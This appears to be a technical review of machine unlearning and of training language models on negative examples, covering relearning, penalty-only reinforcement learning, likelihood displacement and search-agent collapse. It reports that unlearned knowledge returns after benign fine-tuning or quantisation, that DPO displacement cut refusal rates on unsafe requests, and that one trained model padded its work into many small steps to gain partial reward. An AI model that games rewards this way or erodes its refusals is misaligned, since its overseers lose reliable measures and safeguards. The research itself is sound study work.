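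Unlearned content often comes back, and the training that brings it back can look harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. In another, a model that had unlearned business questions recovered them after training on subjects such as chemistry.

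Yoon and colleagues found that text related to the old topic lost most of its advantage in bringing about recovery when related and unrelated text gave the model the same number of updates. Researchers had assumed that recovery depends on how closely the new material relates to the old topic, but Yoon and colleagues thought earlier comparisons were unfair because the related datasets were larger and so gave the model more updates. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much as real descriptions of Harry Potter did.

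They then tested whether the form of a sentence matters more than its topic. A model that knew the TOFU authors unlearned ten of them, and the researchers checked whether it could still give their full names. They tried two kinds of further training:

| Further training | Example | Contains the forgotten names? | Similarity to the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions about the ten authors | Where was this author born? | Yes | 0.23 |
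| Name questions about other authors | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei? | No | 0.45 |

The name questions about other authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names than the questions about the ten authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions about other authors restored forgotten names within a few updates. The questions about the ten authors recovered none, although they contained the names the model had to produce. NPO showed the same pattern. A third method, SCRUB, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but then lost all of that progress.

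The model can't have learned the names from questions about other people, so it must have kept them in some form. A natural interpretation is that unlearning mainly damaged the model's tendency to answer name questions, and that training on similar questions restored it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning and found hardly any change in the first two-thirds of the layers. The differences appeared in the last third, closer to the output.

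Recovery doesn't always prove that unlearning failed, though. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Even a model that had never seen the forgotten facts recovered some of them after further training, presumably because it could infer them from related ones. A fair test therefore gives the same further training to a model that never had the knowledge and counts only the difference in recovery between it and the unlearned model. This objection applies less to Yoon and colleagues' result because invented names are hard to infer.

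Their remedy is to rephrase the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, so that the penalty doesn't fall mainly on one sentence pattern. This reduced recovery of the forgotten knowledge, made forgetting faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents a different method as "almost irreversible". It also cites evidence that, for several existing methods, storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision can restore forgotten knowledge without further training. Developers routinely store weights this way to make models cheaper to run.

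Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* and concluded that current tests are not enough to show that removed material will stay removed after later updates. It is also unclear whether replacement answers make forgetting last longer. Yoon and colleagues' TOFU comparison covered gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB but not AltPO. A model that has learned a false name for an author might be harder to return to the true one, or it might retain both names.

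## Can a model learn to reason from its mistakes alone?

Fixed lists of text are a hard case for penalties, because training can keep penalising text the model no longer produces. Mathematics is an easier case, because a program can check each new answer and training can penalise the mistakes the model currently makes. Zhu and colleagues used this setup to find out what right and wrong answers each contribute to reinforcement learning.

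The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model built for mathematics by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One run updated the model only on its wrong answers and another only on its right ones. For comparison, they also trained it with PPO and GRPO, which learn from both. They then sampled 256 answers to every test problem in MATH and in two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The figures are percentages.

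| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 | AMC, Pass@1 | AMC, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

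On MATH, training that only penalized wrong answers came within a percentage point of PPO's first-try accuracy, and the model did no worse with 256 tries than it had before training. Training that only rewarded right answers also improved first-try accuracy, but with as few as four tries the model did worse than before training (81.6% against 83.7%).

The competition results are much less precise than the MATH results. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so scores of 53.3% and 46.7% mean 16 and 14 problems solved. MATH has 5,000 test problems, and after right-only training the model could no longer solve about 285 that it used to solve within 256 tries.

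The second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this stage switched off. After wrong-only training, it solved 94.0% of MATH problems on the first try, almost equal to the 94.5% it scores with the stage switched on. GRPO reached 93.9%. Right-only training brought no improvement and made the model clearly worse on MATH and AMC23. The model already had the ability, and penalizing failed answers was enough to bring it out.

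The comparison slightly favours the two one-signal runs. PPO and GRPO included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which the researchers dropped from the one-signal runs because those did better without it. Every run also had a very small entropy bonus, so even training on wrong answers alone slightly pushed the model towards less likely tokens.

### Why does the grammar survive?

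A wrong solution consists mostly of ordinary English and correct algebra, and the penalty applies to all of it. Zhu and colleagues explain why this does so little damage. Penalising a token lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its probability, so a doubtful step with a probability of 0.5 is pushed down fifty times as strongly as a routine word with a probability of 0.99.

On average, the routine word's logit should not change. Suppose 100 wrong answers reach the same point in a sentence, and 99 continue with the routine word while one uses a synonym. The 99 penalties lower the routine word's logit by 0.99 in total, and the single penalty on the synonym raises it by 0.99. These changes cancel, as they should if the choice of word is unrelated to the error. In a small batch, the synonym may never appear, and then the routine word's logit falls slightly.

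The 1 − *p* factor also weakens penalties on confident mistakes. If the model gives a false step a probability of 0.99, each penalty on that step is as weak as a penalty on good grammar.

The freed probability also goes mainly to answers that were already relatively likely. This differs from the effect of an entropy bonus, the usual way to keep a model's answers varied. The table shows how the penalty and the bonus would each change the logits of four answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

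| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on A | −0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Entropy bonus | −0.31 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.10 |

The penalty raises B the most, while the bonus raises D, the least likely answer, more than it raises B. This difference matters in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, where nearly every token is nonsense at any given point.

Finally, wrong-only training stops by itself on a problem once the model stops failing it. This works only for problems the model can learn to solve. A problem that is too hard for the model to learn, or that has a mistake in its answer key, keeps producing penalties for as long as training lasts.

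Zhu and colleagues saw performance fall noticeably after hundreds of updates that only penalized wrong answers. They suggest that the built-in protections may be too weak for long training and that some reinforcement may be necessary. The decline did not occur when they also reinforced right answers at a tenth of the weight. This version matched PPO's 76.6% on the first try at MATH and still reached 96.7% within 256 tries.

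When reinforcement for a right answer has a tenth of the weight of a penalty for a wrong one, its share of the total grows as the model improves. When 63% of answers are right, reinforcement has a total weight of 0.063 and penalties have 0.37, almost six times as much. When 90% are right, the totals are 0.09 and 0.10. The training therefore becomes nearly balanced at about the stage where training on wrong answers alone might start to do harm.

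### Other starting models

Both of those models come from the Qwen family, which is unusually strong at mathematics for its size, and Zhu and colleagues name this as a limitation. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three starting models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their two-signal method was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

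| Starting model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, built for mathematics | Improved | Improved | Improved most |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | Learned to guess answers without working them out | Made no steady progress and sometimes wrote garbled text | Improved |

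On the first model, wrong-only training roughly matched DAPO at 32 tries, which agrees fairly well with the earlier result, but it failed on the other two. All three models are based on Qwen, so the method doesn't work on every Qwen model, and how it would perform on other model families remains untested here.

Right-only training was no safer. On the distilled model, it did better than wrong-only training on the training problems but worse on the test problems.

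Tang and colleagues also measured the share of short word sequences in each new answer that had never appeared before, which they called "discovery". Wrong-only training scored highest. They take this as evidence that penalties help a model find new ways to reason, but garbled text would also score well because its word sequences are new.

Tang and colleagues used different models and problems from Zhu and colleagues, and no entropy bonus. They also made sixteen updates from each batch of answers rather than four, so the last few updates penalized answers from a noticeably older version of the model. Such penalties can push the model in the wrong direction, which may have made wrong-only training look worse than it is. The number of updates cannot explain why two models did badly and one did not, because it was the same for all three.

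A little reinforcement appears to have been enough here too. Tang and colleagues ran the weighted method from the earlier study on all three models and averaged the results over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. It scored 37.4, 45.3 and 60.9, against 36.3, 44.1 and 60.1 for DAPO. The second pair of scores is for Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that wrote garbled text without reinforcement. However, the researchers reported each method at the point in training where it scored best on these same benchmarks, so the results would not show a later decline.

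They then varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the advantages of right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Only the ratio seemed to matter, since doubling the weight of right answers had much the same effect as halving that of wrong ones. Results on test problems were best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. This favours penalties more strongly than a comparison with the earlier weight of a tenth may suggest, because DAPO first subtracts the group average, which gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. Halving the weight of right answers therefore leaves penalties with twice the total weight, however good the model becomes.

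Heavy penalties also caused a technical problem. Most training systems generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widened this gap, and giving those answers more weight widened it further. The update then relies on probabilities that differ from those used to generate the answer, which can destabilise training.

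### The unused vocabulary

Garbled text is surprising from a method that moves probability towards plausible alternatives, but the Adam optimiser may explain it. When penalties outweigh reinforcement, Adam can raise the logits of thousands of never-sampled tokens together, which also raises entropy. Decugis and colleagues at Meta proved this exactly only for a simplified version of Adam that keeps the direction of each push and ignores its size.

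Small changes in these logits can ruin a long answer. Suppose 150,000 irrelevant tokens each have a probability of one in a billion at each step. A 1,000-token answer then has about a 14% chance of containing at least one of them. If all their logits rise by 2, each token becomes about seven times as likely, and the chance rises to 67%. A single stray token may do no harm, but the model has to continue from it.

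The trained weights largely match what this account predicts. In unbalanced runs, the main change to the output layer moved more than 99.9% of the vocabulary in the same direction, including Chinese, Russian, Thai and Arabic tokens unrelated to the programming problems. In a seven-billion-parameter model trained with strong penalties, the output layer accounted for about 97% of the total change in the weights, compared with less than 10% under balanced training. The effect was much smaller in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the output layer's share was about 4% with a mild bias towards penalties and 0.7% without one.

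Decugis and colleagues think smaller models benefit from a stronger bias toward penalties because their right answers are too alike. Inside the seven-billion-parameter model, right answers to programming problems resembled one another 2.4 to 4.4 times as closely as wrong ones did, so reinforcing them kept pushing the model in the same few directions. The researchers therefore strengthened penalties by a fixed factor, larger for the smaller model.

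The smaller model's benchmark results give only mixed support for these fixed biases. The table shows percentages on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 |
| Balanced | 37.4 | 62.5 |
| Penalties doubled | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Balanced, with more weight on hard problems | 40.3 | 66.0 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 |

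Doubling the penalties made the model slightly worse, though the difference in first-try accuracy is within the margin of error. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems the model had not trained on, the same change raised first-try accuracy from 37.9% to 43.1%, though the margins of error are again wide.

FADE, the researchers' own method, adjusts the balance between rewards and penalties during training. It strengthens penalties only when entropy falls below a chosen target. If the target is 1.0 and entropy drops to 0.6, for example, FADE divides the negative advantages by 0.6, which makes penalties about 1.7 times as strong. When entropy returns to the target, rewards and penalties have equal weight again. On the 32-billion-parameter model, FADE scored 63.1% on the first try, against 62.0% for balanced training.

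FADE also gives more weight to problems near the model's current level of ability, and most of its gain probably comes from this weighting. Weighting hard problems more heavily, with no bias towards penalties, produced 2.9 points of FADE's 3.3-point improvement in first-try accuracy.

The same study weakens one argument for wrong-only training. Zhu and colleagues treated high entropy as a sign that the model still had many ways to solve a problem, but across Decugis and colleagues' runs, higher entropy tended to go with less variety in the answers. Some of the entropy under heavy penalties may therefore come from irrelevant tokens rather than from extra solution methods.

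Rising entropy also accompanies collapse when training uses both reinforcement and penalties. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B in settings where training was known to collapse. In all four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply as the reward fell. Training stayed stable in all four when they estimated how each token's update would change entropy and discarded the updates that would raise it most. When they also discarded the updates that would lower entropy most, training collapsed earlier than with no filter. On one dataset, Gemma collapsed after about 250 updates with both filters and about 500 with neither. Training on less data therefore cannot explain the improvement from the first filter. Because all these runs included reinforcement, they support the entropy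 explanation but don't test penalties alone.

### Deleting the bad answers

A model could also learn from bad examples while staying close to a fixed reference model. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, presents a method of this kind. The method is meant to produce a model that behaves like the reference with its bad answers removed and the probabilities of the remaining answers scaled up in proportion, much as an ideal learner would respond to being told "wrong".

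To get there, training maximises:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\ln \pi(y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term penalises the rejected answers. The second measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and keeping it small amounts to training the model to imitate everything the reference writes, good or bad. The setting β controls how strongly the model imitates the reference.

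Suppose the reference gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and only B is correct. If training penalises each wrong answer as often as the reference produces it, the best policy depends on β as follows.

| β | A | B (correct) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 48% | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Below 1 | no stable result | | | |

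At β = 1, imitation and penalty cancel for the bad answers, and only B is still pushed up. Below 1, the penalty is stronger and keeps pushing the bad answers down without limit, as gradient ascent does in unlearning. Above 1, each round of training moves the model only part of the way toward B. The researchers usually replaced the reference with the improved model periodically, which at β = 2 would raise B's probability from 25% to 40%, 57% and then 73% over three rounds.

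The method does not need anyone to identify a good answer, but it isn't strictly penalty-only training, because B gains from direct imitation. The model reinforces the reference's whole output and subtracts the part someone marked as bad.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on simple benchmark functions, then on simulated bodies that had to stand, walk and run. In each situation the model proposed four actions, a second network scored them, and training penalised the two with the lowest scores. The model learned well from these penalties alone if β was above about 1, but it could collapse quickly without the pull towards the reference. When it learned only from the two highest-scoring actions, the value of β hardly mattered.

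The most striking result came from a robot-stacking task. The researchers had recordings of 140,000 attempts, many of them bad, and labelled the moves in the first 40,000 as good or bad. A model that imitated all the recordings got an average reward of 24, and one that imitated only the moves labelled good got 27. Imitating everything while penalising the bad moves raised the average to 77, and adding reinforcement for the good moves raised it to 93. The researchers chose the data to make the effect large, so the gap would not be the same size on an ordinary dataset.

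They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences ranked them. Penalising only the lower two raised the reward, but again only with a strong enough pull towards the reference model. Using both halves raised the reward faster, but the model also began exploiting flaws in the reward model soonest, and GPT-4 then judged its replies to be getting worse.

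### The value of a near miss

Models learn more from some wrong answers than from others. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) compared kinds of wrong answers on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren. One question asks which substance is a compound. Table salt is the right answer, and salt water is a tempting wrong one.

The method trains two copies of a model, one to give right answers and the other to give wrong ones, without penalising anything. To answer a new question, it subtracts each option's log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first, because an option that is very likely under the second copy is probably a mistake.

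Mistral-7B scored 60% before training and 66% after training on 6,615 right answers. Subtracting a copy trained on wrong answers raised this to 81%. Most of the gain came early, when increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. So few examples can't teach much science, so the model must already have known many of the answers. The method worked about as well when the original model replaced the copy trained on right answers.

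The researchers then replaced the wrong options with answers to other science questions, or with phrases from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more the model improved. Near misses helped most because ordinary training on right answers had made those answers more likely but had hardly reduced the probability of tempting wrong ones.

Even the unrelated phrases brought accuracy to about 70%, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't come from the mistakes. Subtracting one copy from the other also cancels out the effect of how common a phrase is, and that alone can help on multiple-choice tests. Hamdan and Yuret tested the method only on choosing between options because it can't easily generate answers.

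Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, found a similar advantage in written solutions to mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. In one example, such a solution scored 3.34 on their quality-scoring model, compared with 3.21 for a correct solution and −3.13 for an ordinary wrong one. They then ran DPO with the convincing wrong solutions as the rejected answers and correct solutions as the preferred ones.

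The three starting models, two Qwen and one Llama, had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Convincing errors were the only kind of negative example that improved all three, with an average gain of about two points for the larger Qwen model. Because DPO also reinforces the correct solution in each pair, the result supports using convincing errors as negative examples but doesn't show that a model could learn to reason from mistakes alone.

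### When are mistakes enough?

The clearest requirement is that the model can already find right answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of MATH problems on the first try and 88% within eight tries, so probability taken from a wrong answer had a good chance of moving to a right one. Hu and colleagues, whose failure-only training collapsed, used small models, one of which started at about 2% accuracy. In a model that weak, most of the probability a penalty takes from one wrong answer can only move to other wrong answers.

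Ability alone isn't enough, however. The distilled model was the strongest of the three that Tang and colleagues tested, and it still got worse when trained only on wrong answers. Success also seems to depend on how the training is run. The penalties need to fall on mistakes that the current model is likely to make, which favours fresh samples and few updates per batch. Training also has to stop early or include something that limits how far the model changes, such as imitation of a reference model or light reinforcement of right answers.

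In mathematics, there is little practical reason to leave out reinforcement of correct answers. The program that checks answers identifies both right and wrong ones, so discarding the right ones saves no checking. Learning from mistakes alone matters more where people report only failures or where the model almost never succeeds, though it is least likely to work in the second case.

To test how much the set-up matters, researchers could repeat Qwen3-8B-Base's wrong-only run with four updates per batch instead of sixteen, and then again with a pull towards the starting model. If the model still wrote garbled text, the cause would more likely be its starting probabilities than how its trainers applied the penalties.

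## Why can penalising wrong answers make right ones less likely?

A wrong answer usually contains some correct work. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first mistake came about a third of the way through. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the penalty for a late mistake also applies to the correct steps before it. Similarly, some rats pressed a harmless lever less when they couldn't tell which lever brought the shock.

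### A good search and a bad reading

Suppose a model with a search engine is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. It makes four attempts, and each time it finds a page that gives 1923 as the year construction began and 1932 as the year the bridge opened. The model answers 1932 once, but misreads the page the other three times and answers 1923. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed attempt has −0.25.

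If all four attempts used the same query, the pushes on it add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, so training makes the query neither more nor less likely, even though it was good.

Penalising failed attempts can make a successful one less likely when they contain similar steps worded differently. Suppose the successful attempt searched for "Sydney Harbour Bridge opening" and the failures searched for "when did Sydney Harbour Bridge open". The queries are equally good, but training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. Because the model uses the same weights for both, penalising the second query can also make the first less likely. If this effect is strong enough, the successful attempt becomes less likely even though training reinforced it directly.

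### Preferred answers that lose probability

Researchers first studied this problem in DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The training loss falls, but so does the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap in log-likelihood between preferred and rejected answers.

In an extreme example from *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the question is how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute, and both answers in the pair correctly say 12 minutes. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the rejected answer from −43.4 to −443.2 and that of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −121.5. This widened the gap between them from 29 to 322, but it also made the preferred answer more than 10<sup>46</sup> times less likely.

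When training makes the right answer less likely, the harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single statement with one-word replies. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

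This seems to contradict the earlier four-answer example, in which reinforcing B while penalising D nearly doubled B's probability. That calculation assumed that training could change each logit separately. A real model computes a logit from two lists of numbers, one describing the context and one describing the token. It multiplies the lists item by item and adds up the results. Training on the pair moves the context's numbers in the direction of the numbers for "No" minus those for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

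Suppose the lists have only two numbers, for negative meaning and forcefulness. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 3) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −2), so training only lowers the context's forcefulness. If the context starts at (1, −1), the probabilities change like this:

| Context's forcefulness | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| −2 | 87% | 2% | 12% |
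| −3 | 73% | 0.2% | 27% |
| −4 | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| −5 | 27% | under 0.1% | 73% |

The probability of "No" rises a little at first, while "Never" still has some probability to lose. After that, each step lowers the logit of "No" and leaves that of "Yes" unchanged. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens throughout, so the DPO loss keeps falling.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal activity while it processes each answer. They trained models on groups of 512 answer pairs, with scores that varied between groups. The more similar the two answers in each pair were, the more probability the preferred answers lost, and in the least similar group the preferred answers gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

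Displacement also undid some safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two replies per request, and used DPO to favour refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so training penalised one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, with similar drops on requests held back for testing.

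The models had written these replies themselves, so the rejected ones were not especially rare at the start. The squeezing effect is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, because it is worst for rare outputs.

### The same problem in GRPO

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found displacement in GRPO too. Their term is "lazy likelihood displacement", which also covers correct answers that gain almost nothing. It occurs for a correct answer *y* when

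$$\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y) < \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y) + \varepsilon$$

where ε is zero or a small positive number.

In one experiment, researchers sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, measured how the log-likelihood of the right answers changed, and reset the model. Some right answers became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. Leaving out the penalties for wrong answers usually produced much larger gains.

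The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question asked for the number of odd primes below 30, which is nine. A failed attempt listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight. In another case, the model gave the right answer in the wrong format.

Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR, estimates how much penalising each token in a wrong answer would lower the probability of the right answers in the same group. It then weakens or removes the penalty on the tokens where it would do the most harm. In the primes example, these included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". The method needs no second model, but it needs at least one right answer in the group for comparison.

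Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO in five training runs. The largest gain is weak evidence because it depends on five more correct answers in a 40-problem test, and accuracy fell on two of the larger tests.

Removing all the penalties lowered one model's average accuracy from 41.1% to 39.8%, even though many right answers gained more likelihood than they did with penalties. A rise in the probability of the right answers a model happened to sample is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy.

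### How a search agent collapses

Search agents make the problem worse, because they often search well and then give a wrong answer. In December 2025, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models with three and seven billion parameters that answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward depended only on the final answer. GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps on all four models they tried. One run went through three phases:

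| Training steps | Probability of correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 60 | almost constant | rising |
| About 60 to 120 | falling slowly | still rising |
| After about 120 | falling sharply | falling, then collapse |

In the middle phase, the agent improved while the probability it assigned to its correct answers fell. This may have been harmless, since the agent may have been finding more ways to word a good answer. But the probability started falling well before the reward did, so the decline could have served as an early warning.

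Deng and colleagues repeated the single-update test on a three-billion-parameter model. They used the first 50 training questions and dropped those with only right or only wrong answers. Between steps 120 and 140, correct answers became less likely on more than half of the remaining questions.

By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts opened with a correct search, meaning one that found the same documents as a successful attempt. As the agent got better at searching, its failed attempts contained more good searches for training to penalise. In one pair of attempts, the agent used equivalent queries to look up the winner of rugby league's 2015 NRL grand final and found largely the same documents. It answered "North Queensland Cowboys" in one attempt and "North Queensland" in the other, and exact-match scoring marked the shorter answer wrong.

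According to the paper's theorem, penalties on failed attempts can outweigh the reinforcement of successful ones under two conditions. The failed attempts have low likelihood, which makes each penalty stronger, and the model represents them internally much like the successful ones, so the penalties also push down the likelihood of successful attempts.

The Sydney Harbour Bridge example shows how the conditions combine. Take a word that occurs in both queries and has a probability of 0.9 in the successful one. Assume that the model has only one alternative to the word at each point and that training changes only the last layer. The net push on the word in the successful query is then proportional to

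$$0.75\,(1-0.9) \;-\; 0.75\,(1-p)\,s$$

*p* is the word's probability in the failed queries, and *s* is the similarity of the two contexts, from 0 to 1. The second 0.75 is the combined weight of the three failures.

| Word's probability in failed queries | Similarity 0.2 | Similarity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.060 | +0.015 |
| 0.6 | +0.015 | −0.165 |

With these numbers, either condition alone only slows the word's gain. Together they make it lose probability.

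Penalties can make the model less certain of what it writes, which makes its failed attempts less likely and in turn strengthens the penalties on them. Search results add to the uncertainty because they differ from the model's own text, and each further round of searching lowered the likelihood of what the model wrote.

### A safeguard that acts only when likelihood falls

Deng and colleagues added a term to the loss that discourages the model from making successful attempts less likely, along with attempts from groups that produce no update. If the total log-likelihood of an action, such as a search, is lower than under the previous version of the model, the term penalises every token in it that became less likely. For an action of two tokens, log-likelihood changes of +0.3 and −0.1 would add no penalty, while changes of +0.1 and −0.3 would add a penalty of 0.3 before weighting.

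Without the safeguard, one model collapsed at about step 200. With the safeguard at a weight of 0.01, it collapsed at about step 220, and at a weight of 0.2, training was still stable at step 500. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions, with GRPO measured at its best point before collapse.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with safeguard | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 | 15.4% |
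| Qwen2.5-3B, final answers less protected | 0.312 | 0.440 | 45.2% as published |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37.1% |

The published averages in the second row give a gain of 41%, so the 45.2% looks like a mistake. Most of the improvement in that row comes from another change, meant to encourage more than one search per question. On the larger model, PPO had already reached 0.431, so more than half of the 37.1% gain only brings GRPO up to PPO's level.

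The safeguard needs no extra labels or judge, but it still penalises a good search in a failed attempt. It raises the likelihood of successful attempts after that likelihood has started to fall, so it amounts to reinforcement applied only when needed. Its success is good evidence that protecting likelihood prevents collapse, but weaker evidence that displacement caused the collapse, because keeping a model close to its previous version can stabilise training for other reasons.

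### Penalising only the faulty step

Liu and colleagues address the cause more directly by using a second model, trained to judge individual steps, to find the first mistake in a failed attempt. The correct steps before it get a partial reward of 0.5, and the rest of the attempt gets zero. If those correct steps made up a third of each failed attempt at the bridge question, their tokens would get an advantage of +0.125 instead of −0.25, and the later tokens would get −0.375.

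For the three models tested, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher with this method than with GRPO. The method also updates the model when every attempt fails, which GRPO cannot do.

The second model adds about 10% to the time per training step. A bigger problem was that the trained model learned to split its work into many small numbered steps, which increased how much text counted as correct before the first mistake. Leaving the end of each correct opening unrewarded reduced the problem, but the method still depends on the model numbering its steps.

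*Know When to Stop* (2026) avoids the second model by tracking where the model's own intermediate answers change. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives each reasoning step its own advantage. This raised the share of generated software tests that both triggered a bug and had the correct expected output from 25.2% to 27.7%. Step-level scoring can also correct the opposite error, in which GRPO reinforces useless steps in successful attempts (*Every Step Counts*, 2026).

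It's less clear how much a correct opening helps. Liu and colleagues found eight of 30 competition problems that a model failed in all 32 attempts but could solve when it started from the correct opening of a failed attempt. But the model got 32 new tries from each opening, so it had far more chances the second time.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, made a fairer comparison on 334 harder problems, with 32 tries from each starting point:

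| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 |
| The question and a correct opening | 31 |
| The question, a correct opening and a corrected next step | 80 |

The correct opening did not help by itself on these problems. The model needed a better next step, and penalising the old one would not have supplied it.

### Reinforcing a correction or weakening the penalty

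Yang and colleagues had the model write that next step itself. It compared its failed attempt with a reference solution, found the first mistake and wrote a one-step correction. The researchers then used ordinary training to reinforce the correct steps before the mistake and the correction, followed by reinforcement learning. The final model's accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, which contains olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14% above the starting model's, though some of this gain came from the reinforcement learning.

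This method needs a reference solution for every problem and an extra stage of training. The corrections also often fail. In the final training set, they led to at least one right answer on only 1,076 of 4,048 problems.

A simpler option for preference training is to add ordinary training on the preferred answer to DPO. This prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment. Removing the pairs with the most similar replies increased refusals further, but discarded 95% of the data. Keeping 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

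Developers can also weaken the penalty without deciding which steps are correct. Lan and colleagues multiply it by the difference between the two answers' reward scores. In the printer example, the scores were 0.95 and 0.91, so the penalty shrank to a twenty-fifth of its usual strength. The preferred answer's log-likelihood rose from −14.3 to −10.4 instead of collapsing. But this method needs a reward score for every answer, and an unreliable score would weaken the wrong penalties.

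Mouiche and Bahi's gate weakens the penalty on rejected answers that are already unlikely, and it needs no such scores. Preferred answers gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset they tried. The gap between preferred and rejected answers grew less than under standard DPO. On one model, it grew by about 8.5 to 8.9 log units instead of 14.5. The best threshold for the gate varies between models and datasets, and the evidence that the gate improves the replies themselves comes from only 30 prompts.

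A gate based on rarity doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. If an agent often makes a correct search and then misreads the result, the search is common, so it would still get nearly the full penalty. Search agents would probably also need a check on individual steps.

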